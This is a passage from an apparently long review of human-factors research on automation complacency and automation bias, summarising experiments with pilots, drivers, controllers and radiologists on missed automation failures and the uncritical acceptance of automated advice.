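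Pilots in one experiment behaved somewhat like the first operator. They estimated how closely another aircraft would pass, using a traffic display with automated alerts that were right on 83% of trials. About half of them depended on the alerts. They did better than pilots without alerts when the automation was right, and no worse when it was wrong, apparently because the alerts led them to inspect the raw data more closely. They also underestimated the time remaining before the closest approach. The result shows that an imperfect aid can improve performance without freeing any attention, but not that an aid below 70% would help, since 83% is well above the estimated break-even point.

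Reliability figures from one system are also hard to apply to another. According to a technical note from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the measured accuracy of its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft can be very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. Two alarms with the same reliability percentage may free different amounts of attention. If an alarm often misses faults, a careful operator has to keep reading the gauges between warnings. An alarm that gives false warnings interrupts the operator but leaves the time between warnings free, as long as the operator still trusts it.

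### How much of the task to automate

A designer also has to decide how much of a task the machine should do. At the water works, software could gather the sensor readings, diagnose a fall in chlorine, recommend a dose, or change the dose without an operator. Researchers say the *degree of automation* rises as the machine takes on later stages in this sequence, or does more of the work within a stage.

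A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means that the measure rose with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
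|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task in normal running | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks in normal running | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

The result in the first row is the least surprising, since it mostly reflects machines performing well at the tasks they were built for. The result in the second row matters more for delegation and is much weaker. Three of the eight experiments showed a strong improvement on the other tasks, and five showed no relationship. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments people reported clearly more workload with more automation.

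The last row concerns people who had to resume the task after a complete breakdown. Other experiments address whether people notice a failure that nobody announces. Together, the first and last rows suggest that the designs that perform best in normal running tend to leave people least able to cope without them. The researchers found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without becoming less able to cope, so they doubted the common advice that a medium degree is best.

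The trade-off was sharpest between designs that only analysed information and those that also chose an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation was +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that choosing actions helps operators keep track of the situation. An operator who reads an automated diagnosis and then sets the dose still has to think about the plant, whereas one who watches the software set it does not. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule.

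The method had other weaknesses. The researchers counted a difference between two conditions only if it was statistically significant, so a real but modest effect in a small experiment could be recorded as no effect. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students.

Researchers dispute how far such results apply. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, accept that the meta-analysis chose its 18 studies by reasonable criteria. But they hold that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and that nobody can predict their behaviour from their parts. They doubt that experimental data can forecast performance in any reasonably complex system, and prefer to derive design principles inductively from research in such settings. Their objection is stronger against the exact correlations than against the general pattern. The three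 experiments with experts in realistic simulations showed no obvious difference from the rest, although three are too few to settle the question.

### Relieving the resource that is short

The other tasks often fail to improve, perhaps partly because the automation frees a kind of attention they don't need. On a widely used theory, people have several partly separate attentional resources, for instance for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal material, and for perceiving and acting. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same resource. If the operator at the water works cannot watch two screens at once, a machine that turns the valves will not help much.

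Researchers tested this idea with 60 students who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The students steered it along a set route with a joystick, watched its video feed for enemy soldiers and armed civilians, and watched a map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved. Steering was easy, but the other two tasks competed for their visual attention. One group had automatic driving, and the other heard a sound whenever the map changed but still had to work out what had changed.

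Students identified 48% of the map changes with automatic driving on and 44% with it off. The sound raised the figure from 44% to 64%, but it helped with the task the researchers were scoring, while automatic driving took over a different one. The driving result, a gain of about three percentage points, is therefore the better guide to what happens when people hand over a whole task.

Neither aid had a significant effect on how many threats the students detected, although the researchers had expected the sound to help by freeing the students' eyes for the video feed. The group with the sound also reported more effort and time pressure than the group with automatic driving. The researchers suggested that these students tried harder because the sound made them aware of changes they would otherwise have missed.

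Another result also suggested that attention moved between tasks without any overall gain. In some runs the aid stayed on throughout, while in others it switched on and off in response to the demands of the map task, after a delay. Across both groups, students identified more map changes when the aid stayed on (52% versus 46%) but detected fewer threats (71% versus 75%).

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested a finer division of labour. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator followed a path, responded to abnormal lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. Only the targeting had automated help. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired, while with full automation the computer also fired.

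The pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. Neither time differed significantly from that under manual operation. Hancock takes the faster response with partial automation as some support for keeping the pilot involved. But during full automation the pilots also had to count the targets that the computer destroyed correctly, because Hancock had told them he would ask for the number. Counting may have used up the attention that the automation freed.

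The tracking results are harder to interpret. Hancock reports that pilots followed the path more accurately with either form of automation than without it, and most accurately with full automation. But the paper gives a higher average error for automation (1.37) than for manual operation (1.19). Either the figures or the description must be wrong, so this result is weak evidence that automating one task helps with another.

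Driving also shows that it matters which resource automation relieves. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, which rests the driver's foot but not their eyes. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, points out that a driver using it still has to attend to the road, whereas in a highly automated car the driver can turn to other tasks, "for better or worse". With either system, drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Some of the loss of awareness in experiments on automation may therefore come from what people do with the freed attention, in which case they would be giving up some awareness to get other work done.

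### Attention that goes unused

Freed attention may not go to any task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport in a simulator. At set moments, the experimenters asked the pilots about their state of mind. Pilots were more prone to mind wandering at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. They could have been planning the rest of the flight, but tended to think about unrelated matters. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees mental resources, which then go to such thoughts, but that mind wandering could also make people more complacent.

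If trust in a machine lets the mind wander, people's minds should wander more when the machine is more reliable. The same researchers tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018). Sixteen people supervised an autopilot as it steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot turned the wrong way in 5 of 67 cases in one session and 27 of 67 in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

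Reports of thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Participants trusted the worse autopilot less, but their minds wandered roughly as often with it as with the better one. This counts against trust as the main cause, at least among novices in their first hour, and fits boredom or fatigue better. When their minds wandered, participants also had slightly smaller pupils and blinked slightly more, which Gouraud and colleagues took as a sign that they were taking in less of the scene.

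The experiment doesn't show how much the automation contributed to mind wandering, because nobody flew the aircraft by hand for comparison, and minds also wander during long manual tasks. The participants had no other useful work to do. The data can't show whether mind wandering was linked to missed collisions, because participants missed none in the ten seconds before any question appeared.

Driving researchers disagree about whether partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, frees attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings, with some experiments finding about the same workload as in manual driving. One possible explanation is that supervising the car takes roughly as much effort as driving it.

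*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) looked for spare attention in the brain's electrical activity. Twenty people drove a simulator for six periods of about five minutes each, three by hand and three with partial automation, at different speeds. While driving, they heard a tone every second and pressed a button when they heard the rarer, high-pitched one. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the P3, a positive voltage that peaks roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds after such a tone. Researchers commonly treat its size as a measure of the attention a person gives to classifying the sound.

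The P3 response to the tones shrank during the automated drives, although the drivers rated those drives as less demanding. If automation had freed attention for the tones, the P3 should have grown, as it has in other experiments when the main task became easier. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that either attentional capacity contracts when a task is undemanding, as Young and Stanton theorize, or people put in less effort when the overall demand falls. In either case, the spare capacity that the operator seems to have may not be fully available for the next task or for taking back control.

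However, the drivers responded to the tones about equally fast and with over 98% accuracy in every condition, so the task may have been too easy for a change in attention to affect their scores. P3 size also varies with motivation, which the experimenters did not measure. Because no drive ended with an emergency, they could not tell whether drivers with a smaller P3 would have been slower to take the wheel.

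## Experiments on missed automation failures

If the operator at the water works spends the freed time on the reservoirs, more of the controller's failures should go unnoticed. One of the earliest laboratory tests of this kind of prediction found little support for it.

### Monitoring with no other work to do

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a small block of text giving its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could discover only by comparing numbers. For half the students, a computer aid announced these matching pairs. It reported 22 of the 24, missing one in the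 first half hour and one near the end.

Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to search less than students without it, and they expected the gap to widen as the session went on. They compared how the two groups handled the pairs the aid missed.

| | Early pair: average time to notice | Early pair: caught | Late pair: average time to notice | Late pair: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
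| With the aid | 28.2 s | 20 of 20 | 26.0 s | 15 of 20 |
| Without the aid | 14.1 s | 20 of 20 | 23.9 s | 16 of 20 |

Students with the aid took twice as long to notice its first miss, but by the end the groups hardly differed. This was mainly because the students without the aid had slowed down by almost ten seconds, while those with it had sped up by only two.

The experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on late detection. Each student encountered only one late miss, so the difference between 15 catches and 16 has a 95% margin of error of about 26 percentage points. The students also had good reasons to keep looking. The experimenters had told those with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their task, and everyone had to scan the same blocks of text for Xs, which the aid did not report. The aid therefore freed little attention, and the students had no other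 work to use it for.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested forty people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Participants used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the multitask version, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

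*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a later version of the gauge task. In each ten-minute period, a pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre 16 times. When the automation worked, a red light came on, then went off when the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, the pointer stayed off centre but the green "OK" light remained on. The participant then had ten seconds to press the key for that gauge. If they didn't, the pointer reset itself and the computer recorded a miss.

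Parasuraman and colleagues varied how reliably the automation caught malfunctions. For some participants its reliability stayed high or stayed low, and for others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives the levels as 88% and 52%, while Prinzel gives 87.5% and 56.25%. Prinzel's figures are more likely to be right, because they equal exactly 14 and 9 malfunctions out of 16, and no whole number out of 16 comes to 52%.

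Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability alternated but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

The single-task result rules out the possibility that the failures were too hard to see. It also suggests that Thackray and Touchstone found so little because their participants had no other tasks. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues blamed both the lack of other tasks and the relatively short session. Session length is an unlikely cause, since Thackray and Touchstone's session ran for two hours and the effect that Parasuraman and colleagues found took 20 minutes to appear.

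It is harder to explain why constant reliability was so much worse than alternating reliability. The average level can't be the reason, because alternating between 87.5% and 56.25% averages about 72%, between the two constant levels, and both constant groups did about equally poorly. By Prinzel's figures, the low-reliability automation failed seven times in ten minutes and the high-reliability automation twice. Under the square-root formula, people facing seven failures should have looked nearly twice as often as people facing two.

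Prinzel draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an impression of something when there is no reason to think critically about it, and keeps that impression when it reappears in the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes might prompt the person to reconsider, which consistent automation never does.

The lack of feedback may also matter. Participants who missed a failure saw no consequence, because the pointer returned to the centre by itself, so they could easily overestimate the automation. This might explain the contrast with the flight simulation by Stasch and Mack, where people whose tracking automation failed half the time watched the cursor almost as closely as when they steered it themselves. Those people had to steer again after each failure, so they could hardly overlook it.

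### Whether the participants checked too little

A detection rate of 33% doesn't by itself show that the participants fell short of the optimal observer. As a rough estimate from the checking model, it would correspond to a look about every 30 seconds, if people looked at the gauges at regular intervals and every look during a ten-second failure revealed it. A rate of 82% would need a look every 12 seconds, or about 30 more looks in ten minutes. At one second a look, the group with constant high reliability would have spent 30 extra seconds to catch one more failure. In the same extra time, the group with constant low reliability would have caught between three and four more, at under nine seconds each.

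Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a missed failure matters compared with a lapse in tracking or fuel management. In the gauge task that Prinzel describes, a missed failure affected only the score.

Later experiments provide better evidence that people could have checked the gauges more often without doing worse on their other tasks. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, repeated the comparison with 80 non-pilots, with reliability either constant at 87.5% or alternating between 87.5% and 56.25%. Participants caught 41% of failures under constant reliability and 59% under alternating reliability. The constant group did not track or manage fuel measurably better, as they should have if neglecting the gauges had been a good use of their attention.

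Prinzel's own experiment with 30 people supports the same conclusion. He scored detection on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (every failure caught with no false alarms). Participants averaged 0.77 when the automation's reliability was constant and 0.86 when it alternated. They managed fuel about equally well in both conditions.

This is a stronger argument for complacency than the detection rate alone, but people may have needed more mental effort to watch the gauges under alternating reliability, and a moderate loss on the manual tasks could have gone unnoticed. Participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment also raised more false alarms when reliability alternated, so some of their extra detections may have come from a greater readiness to press the key rather than from closer watching.

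The instructions in that experiment also make its results harder to interpret. The experimenters told participants to pay attention only to tracking and fuel management, but also to correct any gauge failure that the automation missed. A participant who hardly looked at the gauges was therefore following the first instruction. Prinzel told participants to give all three tasks equal attention and still found the difference between constant and alternating reliability.

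Detection rates varied widely between people. In the 2007 experiment, their standard deviation was about 35 percentage points in each reliability condition, so some participants must have caught most failures and others hardly any. Prinzel traced part of the variation to self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they could monitor well. Only the less confident half did clearly worse under constant reliability.

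Prinzel also let participants hand the tracking to automation when the tasks became harder. None of the confident participants did, but 87% of the others did. He concluded that those who handed over the tracking then watched the gauges better than the confident participants, because they had more attention to spare. If so, delegating one task can help a person supervise the automation of another. But his report doesn't give separate detection scores for the harder periods, so his conclusion is a plausible inference from the workload ratings.

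### When failures are rare

Even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed twice in ten minutes, or 12 times an hour, and the less reliable version failed 42 times an hour. No plant would keep a dosing controller that failed this often. Experimenters choose such high rates because they need enough failures in a short session to calculate a percentage, but participants who encounter a failure every few minutes have far more reason to monitor the automation than most real operators do.

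In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant a single failure to catch. Only about half of those who were doing several tasks at once caught it. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays. The studies tested, among other things, whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Bailey and Scerbo found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the display was harder to interpret.

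Experiments with one failure per person are more realistic but less precise. Each participant provides only one yes-or-no result, so if 10 of 20 participants catch the failure, the true detection rate could be between about 28% and 72%. Here too, missed failures don't necessarily show that operators checked too little, because an operator who catches half of such rare failures may already be checking more than is optimal under the checking model.

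The effect extends beyond gauges to driving. In 1999, de Waard and colleagues put people in a driving simulator where automation drove the car. When another vehicle merged ahead and the automation failed to respond, about half of the drivers did not take back control. Some may not have noticed the danger, while others may have seen the vehicle and waited for the automation to brake. Looking more often would help only the drivers who had not noticed.

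Most experiments that test several levels of reliability have found that people catch a larger share of failures when failures are common. May and colleagues found this in 1993, though even people with unreliable automation did worse than those who monitored without any. Bagheri and Jamieson found in 2004 that people were more likely to overlook failures of highly reliable automation, particularly when nobody had explained why it behaved as it did. The 1993 experiment in which the two constant-reliability groups performed equally poorly is therefore something of an exception.

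The general pattern is what the square-root formula predicts, so it can't by itself distinguish complacency from sensible checking.

### The first failure

An operator who has never seen the controller fail has little reason to expect a failure, and might react better to the second one than to the first. Researchers call especially poor detection of the first failure the *first-failure effect*. It has appeared in some experiments but not in others.

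In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students with the aid were slower than those without it only at the aid's first miss, which seems to show a first-failure effect. But the aided students were barely quicker at the second miss, so the argument for the effect depends on assuming that, without the first miss, they would have slowed down as much as the unaided students did. They would then have taken about 38 seconds to notice the second miss instead of 26, and learning from the first would account for the 12-second difference. The aid may instead have spared them some of the fatigue of comparing altitudes for two hours, in which case they may have learned nothing from the first miss.

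When the automation failed many times, participants under constant reliability kept missing failures until the end of the experiment. This counts against a strong version of the effect, in which people miss failures mainly because they do not believe the automation can fail. If that were so, they should miss far fewer after the first one. In the 2007 repetition, detection fell over the session by 23% to 40% under constant reliability and by 4% to 5% under alternating reliability.

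These findings may be compatible if people learn only from the failures they notice. All of Thackray and Touchstone's aided students caught the early miss, and each conflict stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds, whereas the evidence in the gauge task disappeared after ten seconds. An operator at the water works who discovers that the controller has been dosing wrongly for half an hour will probably check it more often for a while, but one whose controller fails and recovers between checks will carry on as before.

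Experimenters' warnings also affect how surprising a first failure is. Thackray and Touchstone told participants that the aid would probably miss a few conflicts, and Prinzel told his that the automation was not always reliable, so neither group had the expectations of someone who had used a faultless system for a year. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring worsened with experience, which suggests that longer use might make a first failure harder to catch, but their study covered only three sessions.

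### Looking and attending

The simplest explanation for missed failures is that people are looking somewhere else. Metzger and Parasuraman found some support for this among air traffic controllers using an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

Looking elsewhere does not fully explain the missed failures, which also occur when the automated task is placed where people already look. In the standard simulation, the gauges sit in a corner of the screen, away from the tracking task that participants have to watch. Prinzel describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre. Participants still monitored poorly when the automation had a constant reliability of 87.5%, but not when its reliability alternated.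 Duley and colleagues found that the effect persisted even when they superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that people steering the target were already looking close to the gauges.

Something besides where people look must therefore contribute. A person can look straight at a pointer without noticing that it has moved, particularly when pointers normally fluctuate and the light beside them is green. Researchers distinguish this kind of looking from attending. A record of eye movements is thus necessary but not sufficient for judging whether someone has monitored properly, because a person who looks often may still go a long time between effective checks. In the checking model, this is a fall in *p*, the chance that a look reveals a failure.

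In Thackray and Touchstone's data, the students without the aid found the Xs about as quickly at the end of the two hours as at the beginning, which suggests that their eyes kept moving over the blocks of text at the same rate. But their average time to notice two matching altitudes in the same blocks rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. They were probably still reading the numbers but comparing them less well. These students had no automation, so the cause must have been something like fatigue rather than reliance on a machine.

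The eye-movement and display-position results are compatible, because an operator who looks away will miss a failure but can also miss one while looking towards the display. Moving the chlorine reading next to the reservoir valves is worth doing because it saves the operator from turning to look, but the operator would still have to think about whether the reading made sense.

### Pilots, controllers and practice

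Most participants in these experiments were students or other people with no experience of the work. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that the effect also occurs in experts, who might be expected to know which failures matter and how to divide their attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers, for example, were better at detecting a conflict manually than with an aid that failed to report it.

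Singh and colleagues tested the effect of practice by training half of their 80 participants with the automated simulation for 30 minutes and half for 60. The longer training helped people respond to failures faster and manage fuel better. It didn't help them notice more failures; they caught 51% after the longer training and 49% after the shorter. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which extra practice at doing the tasks by hand made no difference either.

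An extra half hour of practice is a weak test of expertise, but it does rule out the explanation that people miss failures simply because they are still learning the controls. Hours of practice in which nothing goes wrong can even make people worse at catching failures, because they learn that checking turns up nothing. This would fit Bailey and Scerbo's result. The same reasoning does not apply to practice at finding failures.

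Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used the same family of tasks in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study of 17 active-duty military aviators. The simulation had four subtasks, and the aviators could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The longer they left the automation on, the better they scored, by about one point for every 10% of additional use, but they did not report a lower workload. They were more inclined to delegate tracking and resource management, which change constantly, than the other two subtasks. The study measured the use of automation rather than the detection of its failures, so its results do not bear directly on the effect of constant reliability. They do show trained people gaining from delegation on a task similar to the one where novices missed two failures in three.

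### Whether a second pilot makes up the difference

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. The *flying pilot* controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot, while the *monitoring pilot* checks the flight and handles other duties. If the flying pilot looks less at the basic instruments when the autopilot is on, the monitoring pilot could in principle look at them more.

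Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews to see whether this happened. The pilots averaged about 8,500 flying hours and flew realistic arrivals to London Heathrow in a full-motion simulator. Each took both roles, with the autopilot on and off. Jarvis analysed a 375-second stretch of each flight and compared the time pilots spent looking at two displays. The attitude display shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, and the navigation display shows its position relative to the route.

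| Average seconds spent looking | Flying by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 213 | 48 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58 | 40 |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18 | 52 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36 | 50 |

When the autopilot was on, the flying pilot moved most of that attention away from the attitude display, and the monitoring pilot did the same to a smaller extent. Together they spent 88 seconds looking at it, compared with 271 seconds when one of them flew by hand. Even if they never looked at it at the same moment, the display was unwatched for more than three-quarters of the time. Both pilots looked more at the navigation display. Jarvis describes this as parallel monitoring, because the monitoring pilot's scan shifted in the same way as the flying pilot's instead of compensating for it.

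An invented example shows how this weakens the protection a second person offers. Suppose that switching on the autopilot cuts the flying pilot's chance of noticing a slow drift in pitch from 90% to 40%, and that the two pilots notice the drift independently. If the monitoring pilot's chance stays at 60%, at least one of them will notice it 76% of the time. If the monitoring pilot's chance also falls to 40%, that figure drops to 64%. If the monitoring pilot compensates and raises the chance to 80%, it rises to 88%.

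Jarvis did not introduce any failures, so his data cannot show that these crews would have missed one. The crews could have been dividing their attention sensibly. Short, frequent glances at the attitude display might be enough to catch most problems, and the arrivals' many changes of direction gave both pilots good reason to watch the navigation display. The experiment does show that two people with the same training and the same displays tend to look at the same things, so having a second person watch may add less than it seems to.

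Guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority told pilots to monitor the instruments as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis considered this unrealistic. Under the SEEV model of visual attention, the attitude display is just as noticeable and easy to look at with the autopilot on, but looking rarely reveals anything useful. Pilots learn this from repeated experience, and he doubted that they could override that learning by continuous conscious effort. He proposed that researchers look for ways to make the two pilots' scans complement each other.

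He also warned against the common inference, after an accident, that a crew that overlooked something was monitoring inadequately. Investigators may conclude this without any record of where the pilots were looking. Both pilots may have been monitoring actively but watching the same part of the flight deck.

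## Experiments on accepting automated advice without checking

The operator at the water works monitors the dosing controller. If the works replaced the controller with a program that only recommends a dose, the operator would have to choose the dose, with a recommendation already on the screen. Delegating this kind of judgement differs from delegating monitoring mainly in how much work it takes to check the automation.

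A glance at the chlorine display takes a few seconds, but to check a recommended dose properly, the operator has to test a sample, look up the flow and work out a dose, as they would have done without the program. Suppose this takes ten minutes and the program is right 95% of the time. An operator who checks every recommendation then spends, on average, 200 minutes for each error found. If a wrong dose does less harm than the loss of 200 minutes' work, the operator should accept the advice and put up with one wrong dose in 20. Otherwise checking is worthwhile, but the program then provides only a second opinion and saves no time.

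### Three explanations and what they predict

Mosier and Skitka's three explanations for over-reliance lead to different predictions about when people will accept wrong advice.

If people are saving effort, they should check more when checking is easy and less when they are busy.

If people overestimate the aid, those who think most highly of it should make the most errors. They should also follow it even when contrary evidence is clearly visible, because they give that evidence too little weight.

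If people feel that they share responsibility with the aid, they would likely check less when someone or something else also seems responsible for the result. An operator who alone must sign for each dose would likely check more.

### Pilots and students

In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani had pilots in a full-flight simulator decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. An electronic checklist recommended the wrong engine, and 75% of the pilots who used it followed the recommendation. Among pilots with a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Some pilots would evidently have chosen wrongly without the bad advice, so the difference of 50 percentage points is a better estimate of the electronic checklist's effect than the 75%.

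In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They made omission errors on 55% of the events that the automation failed to announce. When a false alert warned of an engine fire, all of the pilots shut down the engine.

The unanimous shutdown in the second result could reflect the stakes as well as faith in the alert. If leaving a burning engine running is 50 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy one, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 2%. Normal readings on the other instruments might not bring the chance that low.

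When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there, so a person's own account is poor evidence of whether they checked.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured the gains as well as the losses from using an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

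| Average number of events handled correctly | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events where its instruction was wrong | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events it did not announce. Students without the aid missed 3% of those events. (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same error rates in 1999.) Overall, however, the aid helped students handle five more events correctly, because its benefit on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the losses on the other 12.

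The table probably understates the benefit of the aid, because two scoring rules favour the unaided students. Subtracting the other rows from the total shows that these students got full marks on the last six events, presumably because they received no wrong instructions to follow. Skitka also counted any response to an unannounced event as a success, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

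Students with the aid checked less but did not perform measurably better on the concurrent tracking task, as in several of the experiments on freed attention. The two groups rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort.

### What the errors went with

Skitka also asked the students afterwards how reliable the aid had been. On average, they estimated that its announcements were 81% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, and their estimate for the accuracy of its instructions was similarly low. Overestimating the aid's general reliability therefore can't explain why they followed it when it was wrong.

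Differences between students fit the second and third explanations better. Students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). So did those who said it let them off-load responsibility (0.44 and 0.66). The more often students thought the aid failed, the fewer errors they made. Skitka's text states the opposite, that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, apparently because estimates of failure were read as estimates of reliability.

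These correlations don't establish a cause. The students answered after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Across all conditions, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals, although two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss only about 10%. Each partner may have left the checking to the other or to the aid. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which also supports the effort explanation.

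In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, which provides some further support for the third explanation.

### How often the advice must be right

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses, and the wrong response may cause the aircraft to stall, or lose lift. One group had a status display that reported the icing problem, another had a command display that recommended a response, and the third had neither.

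Pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid. Correct advice lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, to 18%, while wrong advice raised it by 59 points, to 89%.

If the aid is right with probability *r*, the overall chance of a stall is

0.18*r* + 0.89(1 − *r*).

An aid would reduce stalls below the unaided rate of 30% only if it were right more than about 83% of the time. One that was right 95% of the time would reduce stalls to about 22%, but one that was right 70% of the time would increase them to 39%.

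The calculation assumes that pilots would respond to wrong advice in the same way however rare it was, but they would probably check a more reliable aid less. Even if wrong advice always caused a stall, the break-even point would only rise to 85%. Better checking would make a larger difference. If pilots caught enough wrong advice to cut the stall rate in those cases from 89% to 60%, the aid would need to be right only 71% of the time.

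The same method can be applied to Skitka's students, who handled 94% of events correctly when the aid was right and 47% when it was wrong. The break-even point is about 80% using the unaided scores in the table as they stand, or about 73% if the unaided students' 82% success rate on ordinary events is the fairer comparison for all events. The aid was right 88% of the time, so it was a net benefit by either estimate. Both break-even points are higher than Wickens and Dixon's estimate of about 70%, but well within its margin of error.

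A single break-even point can also hide differences between situations. In the icing experiment, wrong advice did the most damage when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. If the aid also fails most often in unfamiliar icing, its average reliability will make it look safer there than it is.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The finding is less secure because a later attempt only partly reproduced the difference between the displays.

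In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested 18 participants in a simulated command post, where they decided which units should attack which targets. Some automated aids organised the information and others recommended a decision. Participants decided faster when the automation was correct. When it was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did, but only at the higher of two levels of reliability. At the lower level, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

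### Reading scans and slides

Checking is harder to define with medical images than in a cockpit. A pilot can follow automated advice without looking at the gauges, but someone reading a mammogram has the evidence on the screen along with the advice.

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, along with software that marked suspicious areas. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark properly. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the marks. The readers with the software found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the software had failed to mark properly. Because the two groups took part in separate studies, they may have differed in other ways.

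A reader who missed a cancer here may still have examined the whole film. They may have noticed a faint shadow, seen that the software had not marked it, and decided that it was probably harmless. If the software catches most cancers, the missing mark does make cancer less likely, but the reader gave it too much weight.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

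| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
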